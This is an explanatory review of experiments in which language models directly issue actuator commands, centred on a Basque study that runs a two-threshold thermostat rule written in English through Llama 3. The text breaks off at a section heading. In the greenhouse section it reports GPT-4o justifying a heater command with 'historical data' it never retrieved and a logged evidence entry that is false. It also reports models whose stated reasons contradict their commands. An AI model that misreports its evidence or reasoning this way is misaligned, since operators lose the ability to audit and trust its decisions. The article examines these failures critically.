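# Natural Language as a Direct Control Policy in Safety-Critical Systems

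## How controllers work and where language can enter the loop

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical process, for example by holding an oven near a set temperature, a car at a set speed or an aircraft level. Engineers normally write its rule as equations or program code. They can now write the rule in plain English instead and give it to a large language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives. At every step, the model receives the rule and the latest sensor reading, and its answer goes straight to the heater or motor. A rule that runs this way, with no program written or generated in between, is a language policy.

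According to *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), engineers typically have to remodel and retune a conventional controller when equipment ages or the objective changes, and a controller in service rarely uses the knowledge that builds up in logs, documentation and standards. The paper presents language models as a complement to conventional controllers, since they can express control intent in plain language and interpret documentation. But a language policy has no program behind it that an engineer can read line by line, test and sometimes prove things about. This is most serious in systems where a wrong command can hurt somebody.

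### The feedback loop

A controller works in a loop with a sensor, an actuator and the physical process being controlled, which engineers call the plant. The sensor measures the plant, the controller computes a command from the measurement, and the actuator, such as a heater or a valve, carries out the command. The plant's response changes the next measurement. Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, treat this cycle of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept of control.

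A controller's control policy is the rule that maps the information it has at each step to the command it sends. The policy doesn't require a computer. The centrifugal governor of the 1780s implemented its policy mechanically. A steam engine spun a pair of balls that swung outward as the engine sped up, and a linkage then closed the throttle. In modern equipment, the policy is usually code on a small embedded processor. A policy could plausibly be written in English too, provided that whatever carries it out does so correctly, repeatably and on time.

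Because the parts form a loop, a wrong command changes the plant, which changes the next reading and therefore the next command. Feedback often compensates for the error, which is much of its appeal. Åström and Murray explain that it makes a system insensitive to outside disturbances and to variation in its own components. Badly applied, it produces oscillation or runaway instead. Åström and Murray add that simple reasoning from cause to effect is difficult because each part influences the other, so engineers have to analyse the system as a whole. That analysis includes timing. Even in household heating, the heater and sensor both lag, so a good thermostat turns the heat off a little before the room reaches the target temperature.

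By the definition in Knight's *Safety Critical Systems*, a control loop is safety-critical if its failure could result in loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. NASA's test for software starts with a hazard analysis, a study of what could go wrong and how. The software is safety-critical if it can cause or contribute to a hazard, controls a function that the hazard involves, or helps to prevent the hazard or limit the damage.

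Both definitions depend on consequences, not on the algorithm. The same on/off rule might control a heater in a greenhouse or in an oven that dries solvent-soaked parts, but only in the oven could a heater stuck on start a fire. A separate cut-out that cuts the power when the oven overheats would also be safety-critical, under the last of NASA's criteria.

### An oven with two thresholds

An illustrative oven makes the rest concrete. Its numbers are convenient and describe no real appliance. Once per step the controller takes a temperature reading and sets the heater command to 1 (on) or 0 (off), and the oven then obeys

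next temperature = 0.98 × current temperature + 4 × heater command

With the heater on, the temperature rises toward 200 °C, where T = 0.98 × T + 4 and it stops changing. With the heater off, it falls toward 0 °C, because the formula ignores the warmth of the room. Each step closes 2% of the remaining gap. The operator wants a temperature near 150 °C, which lies between these two limits, so the controller has to keep switching the heater on and off.

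The simplest policy has one threshold, such as turning a heater on below 150 °C and off above it, but this leaves out what to do at exactly 150 °C. Åström and Murray write on/off control as a formula and note that it leaves the command undefined when the reading equals the target. *Relay Control*, a course page about a small laboratory heater, gives a formula that prescribes both on and off at equality, though the code on the same page switches the heater off. Somebody had to decide what happens at equality before the program could run, whereas a language model will return an answer to an English rule even if nobody has decided this.

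The practical trouble with one threshold is chattering, rapid switching on and off. Near 150 °C a heated step adds about 1 °C to the illustrative oven and an unheated step removes about 3 °C, so the heater runs for about three steps, rests for one, and starts again. Noise in the sensor can make this worse. The usual cure is a relay with hysteresis, an on/off controller with two thresholds and a memory:

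- at or below 140 °C, turn the heater on;
- at or above 160 °C, turn the heater off;
- otherwise, keep the last command.

The range between the thresholds is the deadband, where the relay does not switch. Suppose the oven has cooled to exactly 140 °C. The heater comes on, and after n heated steps the temperature is 200 − 60 × 0.98ⁿ. Selected steps of the cycle look like this:

| Step | Reading (°C) | Part of the rule that applies | Heater | Next reading (°C) |
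|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140.00 | at or below 140 | on | 141.20 |
| 1 | 141.20 | keep the last command | on | 142.38 |
| 10 | 150.98 | keep the last command | on | 151.96 |
| 20 | 159.94 | keep the last command | on | 160.74 |
| 21 | 160.74 | at or above 160 | off | 157.53 |
| 24 | 151.29 | keep the last command | off | 148.27 |
| 27 | 142.39 | keep the last command | off | 139.55 |
| 28 | 139.55 | at or below 140 | on | 140.76 |

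Heating takes 21 steps and cooling takes 7, after which the pattern repeats. The heater switches twice in 28 steps, whereas with the single threshold it would switch twice in about four steps. The temperature goes slightly past both thresholds because the controller acts only once per step.

The temperature reading alone does not determine the correct heater command. A display in whole degrees would show 151 at both step 10 and step 24, yet the heater is correctly on at one and off at the other. Likewise, at exactly 150 °C the correct command repeats the last one, so the oven goes to 151 °C if the last command was 1 and to 147 °C if it was 0. *Relay Control* has an exercise in which students sketch the heater command as a function of temperature and explain why no unique function exists.

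The third part of the rule, which repeats the last command from memory, decides the command in 26 of the 28 steps. A controller that only repeated its last command would match the rule on those 26 steps. But if it ran the oven, it would never turn the heater off, and the temperature would rise toward 200 °C.

The three-part English rule also doesn't cover the first step, when no last command exists, so whoever runs it has to supply a starting command. The course page's code sets the heater to off before the loop starts.

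### What a language model does with the rule

Developers train language models to predict the next token, which is a short unit of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models can follow instructions for a new task without having seen worked examples of it. A language policy is conceivable only because of this ability.

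The prompt is the text given to the model. For the oven, it would contain the three-part rule, the current reading, the last command and a request to answer with 0 or 1. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token. For example, at 150 °C with the heater on, the probabilities might be 0.96 for "1", 0.03 for "0" and 0.01 for all other tokens combined (these numbers are also invented).

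Software around the model then has to turn these probabilities into one answer. It can draw at random in proportion to them, in which case the heater would wrongly turn off about three times in a hundred at this prompt. Or it can take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding or temperature zero. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses greedy decoding to have a model write programs for robots, and describes it as deterministic.

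Greedy decoding removes random sampling but not errors. If the model gave "0" a probability of 0.6 at that same prompt, greedy decoding would produce that wrong answer every time instead of just frequently. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of such systems, treats it as a basic property of language models that identical prompts can yield different outputs. This statement covers models in general, not greedy decoding in particular, so greedy decoding could still be deterministic, but it is a reason to measure repeatability instead of assuming it.

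The prompt must also include any information the model needs from earlier steps, because in this plain set-up nothing else carries over. If the prompt omits the last command, the model has no basis for a correct answer anywhere in the deadband, however well it follows instructions.

### Four arrangements

People describe quite different systems as "controlling a machine with language". These systems differ in how they produce the actuator command at each step, and therefore in what an engineer can inspect.

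In the code-generating route, the model turns language into a program that runs the machine. Liang and colleagues gave a model instructions such as moving a red block to the right, 5 cm at a time, while it is to the left of a blue bowl. The model wrote a short Python loop that compared the two positions and called an existing routine to move the block. For the oven, a model would write the relay once, in a few lines of code. An engineer could test those lines at 140, 150 and 160 °C with both values of the last command, and the oven would then run without the model.

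Åström and Murray had already described tools that automatically turn a control design into code, with the advantage that engineers can carefully verify the code generator. A language model cannot be verified in this way, so each program it writes has to be checked, and the designer decides how thoroughly. Before running a program, Liang and colleagues' system checked it and rejected it if it imported other software or used certain risky Python features. This guards against dangerous code but does not establish that the program matches the instruction. The model can also stay in the loop while the program runs. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the program has to find "the left most block" again on each pass, using a second routine that relies on the model to interpret the phrase.

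In the second arrangement, a conventional controller operates the actuator and the model adjusts the controller's settings. Du and Chan describe an inner loop that works in milliseconds and a model that selects new targets, limits, thresholds or gains every few seconds or minutes (a gain sets how strongly a controller reacts to an error). The settings stay fixed between updates. On the oven, an operator might report a delicate load and the model might lower the thresholds from 140 and 160 °C to 130 and 150 °C, but the coded relay would still do all the switching. A bad number from the model would shift the band, possibly to harmful temperatures, but the relay would still follow its rule.

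Du and Chan build their whole framework on this division and hold that the model should never replace the lower-level controller. They argue that models are far too slow for the fastest inner loops, though this objection matters little for an oven that changes by a degree or so per step. They also argue that existing theory can prove things about the supervised arrangement. They present this second point as a limit on what anyone can currently prove, not a fundamental barrier to putting a model in direct control.

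Under a language policy, a language model receives the written rule, the sensor reading and the last command at every step, and its answer is the next command. In *Natural-Language Relay Control for a SISO Thermal Plant*, Rojas-Ordoñez, Segura and colleagues (2025) ran a relay rule this way on a simulated thermal process, with the model's answer as the heater command. The process is single-input, single-output (SISO), meaning it has one command and one measured quantity.

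The fourth arrangement is the vision-language-action model, which takes an instruction and camera images and outputs movements for a robot. Here too the model's output drives the machine, but the rule comes from training on examples, which developers continue until the model produces suitable movements from the images. Liang and colleagues complain that learning the whole path from language to action takes copious training data that is expensive to collect on real robots. An instruction such as "put the can on the shelf" specifies only the result, and the model's trained parameters determine how the arm moves.

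So two of the four, the language policy and the vision-language-action model, have no intermediate code. In both, ordinary software still builds the prompt and passes on the answer, but no program contains the control rule. In the other two, a program that an engineer can examine computes each actuator command.

The two code-free arrangements differ in whether the model is given a policy or a goal. "Keep the oven near 150 °C" is a goal, which the single threshold, the two-threshold relay and a heater with continuously variable power would all satisfy. "On at or below 140, off at or above 160, otherwise keep the last command" is a policy, because a person who knows the reading and the last command can work out the one correct output by hand. If the reading is 150, the last command was 1 and the model outputs 0, the model has made an error, and an engineer can identify the step where it happened.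 Under the goal alone, the same output might be part of a good strategy, and the engineer would have to watch the oven for a while to find out.

A designer can also give a general-purpose language model only the goal and let it output a command at every step. This setup has no intermediate code and looks much like a language policy from outside, but nobody has written down its switching rule.

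## The thermostat rule written in English and run by a language model

Five researchers at IKERLAN, a technology research centre in the Basque Country, and at the University of the Basque Country ran the relay experiment, which they call a proof of concept. Their paper, *Natural-Language Relay Control for a SISO Thermal Plant*, appeared in *Applied Sciences* on 9 December 2025. They compared the language policy with a conventional programmed relay that had the same thresholds, to test whether the model could carry out the English rule reliably enough to reproduce the programmed relay's behaviour.

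### The simulated plant

The simulation computes the temperature once per step from an equation of the same form as the illustrative oven's:

next temperature = a × current temperature + b × heater command

Here a is the fraction of the temperature that carries over from one step to the next, and b is the temperature increase from one step of heating. The example oven has a = 0.98 and b = 4.

If the heater stays on, the temperature settles at b / (1 − a), and if it stays off, the temperature falls toward zero. The paper uses these limits to confirm that the relay can work, which requires the upper limit to be above the upper threshold and the lower limit to be below the lower one. An oven with a = 0.98 and b = 3 would level off at 150 °C, below the upper threshold of 160 °C, so the relay would never switch the heater off.

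They also relate a to the time constant of a physical oven, which is the time the oven takes to close about 63% of the gap to its final temperature. If τ is the time constant and Ts the time between steps, then a = e^(−Ts/τ). For a = 0.98, the time constant is about 49.5 steps. They chose their own value of a to represent slow industrial heating, which leaves the model time to answer between steps.

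The target is 150 °C with a tolerance of 10 °C either way, so the thresholds are 140 and 160 °C, as in the illustrative oven. The paper recommends choosing a deadband to suit the plant's speed, because a narrow one causes chattering and a wide one slows regulation. In that oven, a deadband of 2 °C would achieve little, since the oven cools by about 3 °C in a single unheated step.

### From a reading to a heater command

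The model is a version of Meta's Llama 3. It runs on an ordinary desktop processor through Ollama, a program for running language models locally, so the system doesn't have to send readings to a cloud service.

It receives two pieces of text. The first is a fixed system prompt that contains the rule. The authors begin their paper with the way an operator might put it, turning the heater on when it's "too cold" and off when it's "too hot", but their prompt replaces such phrases with explicit temperatures. The second piece is a short template that software fills in at every step with two numbers, the last available temperature and the previous command. One step of the loop then goes as follows:

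1. The software fills in the template and sends both pieces of text to Llama 3.
2. The model produces a single token by greedy decoding.
3. An output check accepts the answer only if it consists of exactly one character, 0 or 1.
4. If the answer is anything else, the software sends the same prompt again, up to a fixed number of times. The authors recommend a limit of two or three.
5. If every attempt fails, a fallback controller, which is the coded relay, supplies the command.
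6. The simulation applies the command and computes the next temperature.

Suppose the last reading was 157.53 °C and the previous command was 0. Under the rule, the command stays the same, so the correct answer is 0. The check tests only the form of an answer, so it rejects a sentence beginning with "The" but accepts a 1, which turns the heater on when it should be off.

Retries can help under greedy decoding only if the model's output still varies. If the same prompt always produces the same token, resending a rejected prompt produces the same rejected token. The paper describes retries as a remedy for transient glitches and the fallback as protection against the non-determinism inherent in language models, so both safeguards allow for variation that greedy decoding is supposed to remove.

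The fallback also requires somebody to program the relay before the language policy can run. Although the model generates no program, the loop still contains the complete rule as code. A relay takes only a few lines, but a designer who hoped to avoid programming a more complicated rule would still have to program it or find another fallback.

The last available reading is one step old, so each decision comes one step late, which affects the results. When the illustrative oven first passes 160 °C, at 160.74 °C, a controller with this delay still has the previous reading of 159.94 °C, so it heats for another step and the oven reaches 161.53 °C. The coded baseline has the same delay so that both controllers have identical information.

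### What the runs showed

The paper's main measure is pointwise agreement, the share of steps at which the two controllers issue the same command. The other measures are how often each controller switches the heater, band time (the share of steps with the temperature between the thresholds), overshoot, how soon the temperature first enters the band, and how long the model takes to answer.

In the run they present as representative, they report 100% agreement and 20 switches for each controller. The model gave a valid answer at every step, so the fallback never supplied a command and the agreement comes entirely from the model's answers. Because the fallback applies the same rule as the baseline, a run that relied heavily on it could score well even if the model performed badly.

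The oven was within the 140 to 160 °C band for only 70% of this run. The coded relay chose the same commands, so this low figure isn't evidence against the model. The delay and the warm-up from the starting temperature both reduce time in the band. Once the illustrative oven is warm, a flawless relay keeps it in the band on about 93% of steps if it acts on the current reading, but on slightly under 80% if it acts on the previous one. Most of the difference arises at the bottom of the cycle, where the oven often cools below 135 °C before the heater responds and then needs several steps to climb back to 140 °C.

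The authors ran a longer simulation of 1,000 steps to look for drift or instability. They report that the temperature rose and fell between the thresholds in a steady sawtooth throughout. Each prompt contains only the rule and two numbers, so no conversation builds up that could gradually change the model's answers. A longer run therefore mostly repeats the same heating and cooling cycle.

They then added random noise to the temperature that the controller receives, while the simulated oven still followed its equation. The language policy switched the heater 21 times, compared with 20 without noise. From the same starting command, one extra switch leaves the heater in the opposite state at the end of the run. A brief false switch that the controller then reversed would have added two switches. The noise therefore seems to have slightly shifted the timing of the cycle, with little sign of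 chattering.

This filtering comes from the rule's two thresholds, as in any relay with hysteresis, whoever or whatever carries out the rule. The paper instead attributes it to an implicit filtering ability in the natural-language logic. The model's contribution was to keep following the rule when the readings were irregular, which is a useful finding but a smaller one than a new kind of robustness.

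They also describe tests that vary a and b, the two numbers that define the oven. They "expect" agreement to remain high in these tests because the switching rule doesn't change. They give no agreement figures in the text, and the table they cite has a title about measurement noise.

### Removing the memory from the rule

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. This one removed the instruction to keep the last command. The new prompt specified an output of 1 below 150 °C and 0 at or above it, so it also defined the output at exactly 150 °C.

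| Rule in the prompt | Switches | Band time |
|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds, keep the last command between them | 20 | 70% |
| One threshold at 150 °C | 58 | 92% |

The heater switched 2.9 times as often, and the temperature stayed closer to 150 °C. The paper describes this as a bad trade because frequent switching wears out the actuator. Time within the temperature band rose by 22 percentage points, though the paper calls the gain slight in one place and negligible in another. If an oven's load spoils outside the band, an engineer might well accept the extra wear, or choose thresholds closer together.

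This experiment tests the rule and provides little evidence of the model's reliability. A coded relay with a single threshold chatters too, as *Relay Control* notes, so 58 switches are roughly what we should expect from a controller that follows this rule correctly. The heater's behaviour did change in the expected direction when the authors edited the English, which is some indirect evidence about the model. To measure reliability, they would have to count the steps at which the model departed from whichever rule was in force, across many runs, with readings near the thresholds and different wordings of the rule.

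### What the authors claim

Rojas-Ordoñez and colleagues conclude that natural language can serve as a "direct and deterministic control policy", without any intermediate code. They give several reasons. Both controllers implement the same relay and receive the same information. The output check allows only two answers. Greedy decoding prevents the model from sampling a different answer, and the one-token limit prevents it from adding an explanation. Explicit thresholds remove the ambiguity of a phrase like "too hot".

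The output check limits which answers can reach the heater but doesn't determine which of the two the model gives. Greedy decoding, if it works as described, makes the answer repeatable but not necessarily correct. Explicit thresholds make it possible to tell which answer is correct. None of these establishes that the model gives the correct answer. The evidence for that is the measured agreement from a single representative run.

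The evidence for determinism is weaker. The paper infers determinism from its settings instead of testing it by sending the same prompts many times and counting how often the answer changes. It lists statistics over multiple runs as future work. The result shows that the model followed the rule in the reported run, but one run cannot show whether the model would give the same answers in another run, on another machine or after a software update.

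They argue that language is often ambiguous because people specify too little, not because language itself is limited. Writing the prompt is then equivalent to tuning a conventional controller. Their argument seems right for the thermostat, since "below 140 °C" leaves much less to interpretation than "too cold", and a designer can add such conditions until every case has an answer. Even so, the authors had to specify that "between" includes both endpoints to make the English match the coded rule. As a rule becomes more precise in this way, it becomes more like the program it was supposed to make unnecessary.

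They then suggest that operators could adjust the controller by asking it to be "less sensitive", which would widen the deadband. This gives up the precision their argument depends on. An operator who says this hasn't said whether the thresholds should move by 1 °C or 10 °C, or whether both should move. If the model chooses, nobody has specified the new rule, and there is no coded baseline to compare it with. If a person has to translate the request into numbers first, the operator is back to setting thresholds. The reported experiments don't test such a request.

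In this experiment, an equation models the oven, and the English text states when to switch the heater. The language model outputs only a 0 or a 1 and never has to predict a temperature. A person who knows nothing about heat can follow "off at or above 160" correctly, and so can a line of code. A correct sequence of switches therefore isn't evidence that the language or the language model represents the physics, and it doesn't support the broader claim that natural language can model physical reality.

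### The limits they set

The authors describe their work as a study of one slow plant with a binary command. They add that the model provides no formal stability guarantee beyond that of the relay rule.

To illustrate the last limit, suppose a coded relay controls the illustrative oven with the one-step delay, starting from below 140 °C. The oven gets hottest after a reading just under 160 °C. The next temperature is below 0.98 × 160 + 4 = 160.8 °C, but the delay keeps the heater on for one more step, so the temperature can rise to at most 0.98 × 160.8 + 4, or about 161.6 °C. The relay then turns the heater off. An engineer can therefore promise that this oven will never exceed 161.6 °C if it follows its equation.

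The same calculation covers the language policy only if the model answers 0 at every reading of 160 °C or more. An engineer can confirm this for the coded relay by reading the program. The model behaved this way in the reported runs, but that behavior cannot be derived. Without this condition, the equation guarantees only that the oven will not exceed 200 °C. The proposed future work is to check the English policy formally against the coded rule and to monitor the loop while it runs. A formal check of the text would help to show that the rule matches its designer's intent, although the model could still carry it out wrongly.

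For faster plants, or plants with several inputs or a continuously variable command, they think it may be better for the model to supervise a conventional controller by adjusting its targets. In their survey of earlier work, they describe natural-language control as a supervisory layer above proven methods and say explicitly that it doesn't replace them. In their own experiment, however, the model replaces the relay. They propose this arrangement for teaching, rapid prototyping and low-risk industrial applications. They don't claim that it is ready for an oven where a heater stuck on could start a fire.

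### What the paper leaves unclear

The most important uncertainty is about the main result, which is how often the two controllers agreed in the representative run. The paper reports 100% agreement and describes it as absolute, but elsewhere, apparently about the same run, it states that the controllers matched on "most steps" and discusses "the few mismatches".

The paper explains the mismatches as coinciding with steps where the output check rejected the model's answer and the fallback took over, but it also reports no such steps in the representative run. The fallback applies the same rule as the baseline, so if both have the same reading and the same last command, they must choose the same command. A step on which the fallback acts should therefore count as an agreement, unless the scoring used the rejected answer instead of the command that reached the heater.

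The text also describes a plot of the difference between the two controllers' commands, with spikes at the rejected answers, but the caption of the figure it cites is about measurement noise. Another passage describes a comparison of the language policy with the coded relay, but the caption of its figure describes the ablation. Readers therefore cannot tell from the figures whether the two controllers' commands ever differed.

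The paper's conclusion reports no disagreements in the "ideal simulation logic", and another passage reports that all answers were valid in the "robust simulation logic". The paper defines neither phrase, so it is unclear whether they refer to the runs in which Llama 3 chose the commands. This matters because the experiment is evidence about language models only to the extent that a language model produced the answers.

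The paper's discussion of noise has a similar gap. It says agreement may fall when a noisy reading pushes one controller across a threshold while the other remains just inside, but the comparison was designed to give both controllers identical information. Two correct relays with the same noisy reading and last command cannot end up on different sides of a threshold. A disagreement would mean that the model had made an error or that the two controllers had received different inputs.

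It's also unclear whether the baseline controlled its own oven. In the method description, the simulated temperature follows the model's commands, while the coded relay either computes its answers alongside or runs separately. With 100% agreement, the same starting point and no noise, this makes no difference because both ovens would pass through identical temperatures. If there were mismatches, the baseline's 20 switches could be either the times the relay switched its own oven or the times its answer changed while the model controlled the oven.

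Finally, the paper doesn't specify the exact model. It gives "llama3:{size}" as an example, with a placeholder for the size. Size can matter a lot for a rule of this kind. In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a heating rule that also continues the previous action inside a band. An untuned model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with the coded rule on 39.5% of steps, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3, in a separate test, agreed on 98.47%. Both received hints after wrong answers. The Basque team suggests smaller models for future embedded controllers, where such a drop would matter most. Their data and code are available only on request, so anyone working from the published text alone has to choose a Llama 3 model, and that choice might change the result.

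## Other experiments in which a model chooses the actuator command

Most other experiments in which a language model directly controls an actuator give the model a goal, such as keeping a box at 27 °C, instead of a policy like the thermostat rule. The researchers have no correct command to compare each answer with, so they mostly report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the target temperature and the measured one. This error measures how well the loop performed, but it gives much less information about whether the model followed the text.

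Two papers are less similar to the thermostat experiment than their descriptions suggest. *LLM-Based Querying and Prognostic Evaluation in Industrial Control Systems* (Kernács and Hornyák, 2025) compares a model with rule-based controllers on a simulated industrial process. The conference abstract claims that the model could emulate certain rule-based behaviours, but gives no figures. In *Sensory-Motor Control with Large Language Models via Iterative Policy Refinement* (Carvalho and Nolfi, 2025), the models write Python programs between runs, and the programs choose the commands. This is a code-generating route, although the paper describes the models as directly controlling actuators.

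### Five models and a heated box

Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) had five language models regulate the air temperature in a box measuring 50 × 50 × 60 cm. Each model could set a heater from 0 to 1 (full power) and switch on a fan that replaced warm air with outside air. Every 60 seconds, for about 360 minutes, the model received the current temperature, the outside temperature and a target that changed over time. It returned a heater setting, a fan command and a short explanation. Software enforced a fixed answer format and requested a new answer if the plan was invalid.

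The prompt contained the goal, the facts that the fan lowers the temperature and the heater raises it, and an instruction to use smaller settings when the temperature is near the target. It is unclear whether the models controlled the real box or a simulation of it, because the paper refers to controlling a real-world system but also describes the models as receiving values from a "simulated model".

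Qwen-3 14B had a mean error of 0.086 °C, and Mistral 7B and GPT-4o also had mean errors below 1 °C. The two smallest models, Gemma-3 1B and Phi-4 Mini, left the box several degrees too cold for most of the run, with the fan on and the heater very low. Qwen-3 did better than GPT-4o, which is probably much larger, while using less heating and fan time, so model size doesn't fully explain the results.

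An average error under a tenth of a degree is good by household standards. But the study didn't test a conventional controller on the same box, so we can't tell whether a few lines of code would have done better. The paper also doesn't mention repeated runs.

The researchers present the models as interpretable controllers because each command comes with a reason, though they warn that the stated reason may not match the process that produced the command. Some of the explanations they print are useful. With the box at 25 °C and a target of 20 °C, Phi-4 Mini set the heater to full power (1.00) and explained that it was increasing the heater to reduce the temperature, contradicting the prompt. Anyone who read the explanation would spot the error at once, but a check on the command's form would accept the command because 1.00 is a legal heater setting.

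In other cases the command does not match the stated reason. In one of the paper's examples, with the box at 28.2 °C and the target at 26.7 °C, GPT-4o proposed reducing the heater to zero but submitted a plan that kept it at half power. The paper nevertheless reports that its two strongest models always acted in line with their explanations.

### An instruction that put saving first

The researchers then changed the prompt to make minimal heater use the first priority and accurate temperature the second. Qwen-3's error rose only slightly, from 0.086 to 0.098 °C, and GPT-4o's stayed below 0.2 °C. Mistral's rose to 6.536 °C, the largest of the five.

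The text ranked limiting heating above reaching the target temperature, but the paper treats the result as Mistral's failure to balance the two objectives. Taken literally, the ranking means that no improvement in temperature justifies any avoidable heating, and the surest way to minimise heating is to leave the heater off. The outside air was at 20 °C and the target thirty minutes into the run was 26.83 °C, so a box at the outside temperature would have missed the target by 6.83 °C. Mistral's average error is roughly what we would expect from a controller that followed the first priority and gave up on the second.

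On the same reading, Qwen-3 did not follow the instruction. It cut its heating, apparently in part by running the fan less, which wasted less heat, but it still heated enough to stay close to the target. It acted as if "minimal" meant no more than the target requires, which is almost certainly what the researchers wanted. That interpretation is welcome when the system is a box of warm air, but a model that traded a first-priority pressure limit against a second-priority production target would be dangerous.

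Mistral also made a mistake at minute 30, when the box was 3 °C too cold. It set the heater to 0 and switched the fan on, explaining that it would first use the fan to reduce the temperature. Leaving the fan off would have kept the box warmer without using more heating, so switching it on was wrong regardless of how the two priorities were ranked in the text.

The fan may have done most of the damage. The paper models the box with this equation:

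rate of temperature change = heating power / (air density × volume × heat capacity) − airflow × (inside temperature − outside temperature) / volume

With the heater and fan both off, both terms are zero and the temperature stays constant, because the equation ignores heat lost through the walls. If the experiment ran on this equation, an idle heater alone could not have cooled the box. A real box would also lose heat through its walls. In either case, the fault lies with both the instruction, which allowed the idle heater, and the model, which added the fan.

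A programmed controller avoids part of this problem because somebody has to put a number on the trade-off. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, used model predictive control on a miniature greenhouse with the same dimensions and the same two actuators. This conventional method predicts the effect of possible commands and picks the ones with the lowest total cost. Their cost for one step, with the penalty on energy use switched on, was

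cost = 10 × (target − temperature)² + fan² + heater²

An error of about 0.32 °C adds a penalty of 1, the same as a full step of heating at maximum power. This controller therefore limits heater use only when the temperature is already close to the target. The English prompt also penalised heater use, but it specified nearly the opposite behaviour by putting economy first at any distance from the target.

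In the penalty runs, Gemma-3 also tracked the target better when prompted to save heating, because it used the heater more than before. Phi-4 Mini improved when given a similar prompt to save fan time, because the box had been too cold and it cut its fan use. The error figures alone do not show that only Phi-4 Mini followed its instruction.

### The greenhouse and the query that never ran

*Large Language Models for Control* uses the same miniature greenhouse, a physical box with a 100-watt heater, fans, sensors and a live plant. GPT-4o chose the heater and fan settings. One version of the controller had only the prompt. Another could query a database of earlier runs, and others could test candidate commands on a prediction model before choosing.

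All the versions could follow a changing target. The extra tools changed the style of control more than its accuracy. The database version tended to run the heater either near zero or near full power, and some of the prediction versions oscillated close to the target. The paper reports errors only in a chart, where the database version and one of the prediction versions have the lowest. When prompted to use the fan less, the prediction versions did so, but they then tracked a falling target less well because the fan is the main way to cool the greenhouse.

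Rasheed and San's group also compared GPT-4o with conventional model predictive control and with a controller trained by trial and error, using a greenhouse as the test case. In their abstract, they write that model predictive control performs robustly and predictably, and that language models offer flexible interaction when they have prediction tools. Østensen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that language models are on a par with the other two controllers, which is more favorable to language models than the abstract is.

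The individual commands printed in *Large Language Models for Control* are more revealing than the chart. In one example, the target was 31.0 °C, the greenhouse was at 28.4 °C and the outside air was at 22.6 °C. The prompt included an instruction to use the record of an earlier run as a guide. GPT-4o's first database query returned the start and end times of that run, but the second, which should have fetched the readings, never ran. GPT-4o still set the heater to 0.75 and switched the fan on, citing "historical data" that it did not have.

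This can't be detected from the form of the command. A heater setting of 0.75 is legal, and it's plausible for a greenhouse that is 2.6 °C too cold. Turning on the fan is more suspicious, because the fan draws in colder air. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-4o did retrieve readings from the same earlier run, and the fan is off in every row shown. The record GPT-4o claimed to follow would therefore probably have supported keeping the fan off.

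The paper proposes a simple program that blocks any command unless the database has returned at least one row. This would have caught the failure. The paper also argues that a log of the prompt, the evidence and the decision lets people see such failures quickly, which is true as long as the log is accurate.

The paper's next example raises doubts about that. GPT-4o asked a predictor about four heater settings, with a target of 30 °C. The predictor forecast 30.08 °C at full power and 28.93 °C at a setting of 0.8. The entry under "retrieved evidence" then lists 0.8 as the setting that came closest to 30 °C, and GPT-4o chose it. That entry is false, since full power came closer, although GPT-4o also gave a separate reason for its choice, that full power might overshoot. The paper presents the example as a success. It prints only summaries of the exchanges, so the error could have been introduced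 when they were condensed.

Østensen and colleagues print a log with a discrepancy that is harder to explain. The log describes an earlier run whose start and end times match, to the second, those of the run in the greenhouse paper. Its evidence section contains a prose summary in which the heater stayed at 0 and the fan ran throughout, but the rows in the greenhouse paper show the heater between 0.42 and 1.00 with the fan off. Unless the two teams used different databases, one of these records is wrong, and an auditor with only one of them could not tell whether it was the wrong one. Ordinary software that copied the query results straight into the log would remove this doubt.

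### Two heaters and a checking loop

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) reports a numerical comparison between language models and a conventional PID controller, which computes its command from the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. The plant is a pair of small laboratory heaters. A fan blows constantly on one of them to imitate a fault, and the controller has to hold the average of the two temperatures at a target.

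The language model receives both temperatures, the current powers and a description of the heaters, and proposes two powers between 0 and 0.3 watts for the next 30 seconds. A first check tests whether the proposal would move the average temperature closer to the target, and a second tests whether the powers lie within the limits. If the proposal fails, the model receives further prompts describing the problem and proposes new values. After a fixed number of rounds the software applies the best proposal available.

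| Controller | Plant | Time-weighted mean absolute error | Re-prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | hardware | 0.76 | none |
| GPT-3.5 | hardware | 1.03 | 59 |
| PID | simulation | 0.21 | none |
| GPT-3.5 | simulation | 0.62 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | simulation | 0.82 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | simulation | 1.29 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 | simulation | 1.88 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | simulation | 2.12 | 8 |

The abstract describes the language-model controller as performing similarly to PID. On the hardware, GPT-3.5's error was 35% larger than PID's. In simulation it was almost three times as large, and every other model did worse.

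The simulation was also easier for the models because it paused while they answered. On the hardware, an answer took 34 seconds on average, longer than the 30 seconds it was meant to cover. Meanwhile, the heaters kept following the old command, so the readings in the prompt went out of date. Vyas and Mercangöz think this mismatch caused many of the extra re-prompts, which made the answers even slower.

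The models also handled the physics poorly. In some cases they ignored heat losses, or gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In one forecast, the temperature rose by 3.7 degrees between the 3rd and the 30th second, when the correct rise was about 0.5. The correction loop first prompts a model to calculate the temperatures after 30 seconds, then prompts it for new powers based on the result, so a bad forecast can lead to a bad correction.

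The prompts printed in the appendix contain errors. The task line for the second heater names the first heater as the one to adjust, although the description below it names the correct one. The power checker's stated goal gives an upper limit of 30, but the other prompts use 0.3 watts. If the team ran these prompts as printed, the models had to compensate for the mistakes, which no compiler would have caught.

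According to the abstract, the re-prompting loop plays a critical role, but the results table has no run without it. In a separate planning test in the same paper, after most re-prompts the model returned to a path despite instructions in the prompt to avoid it.

### Formulas against a free-form controller

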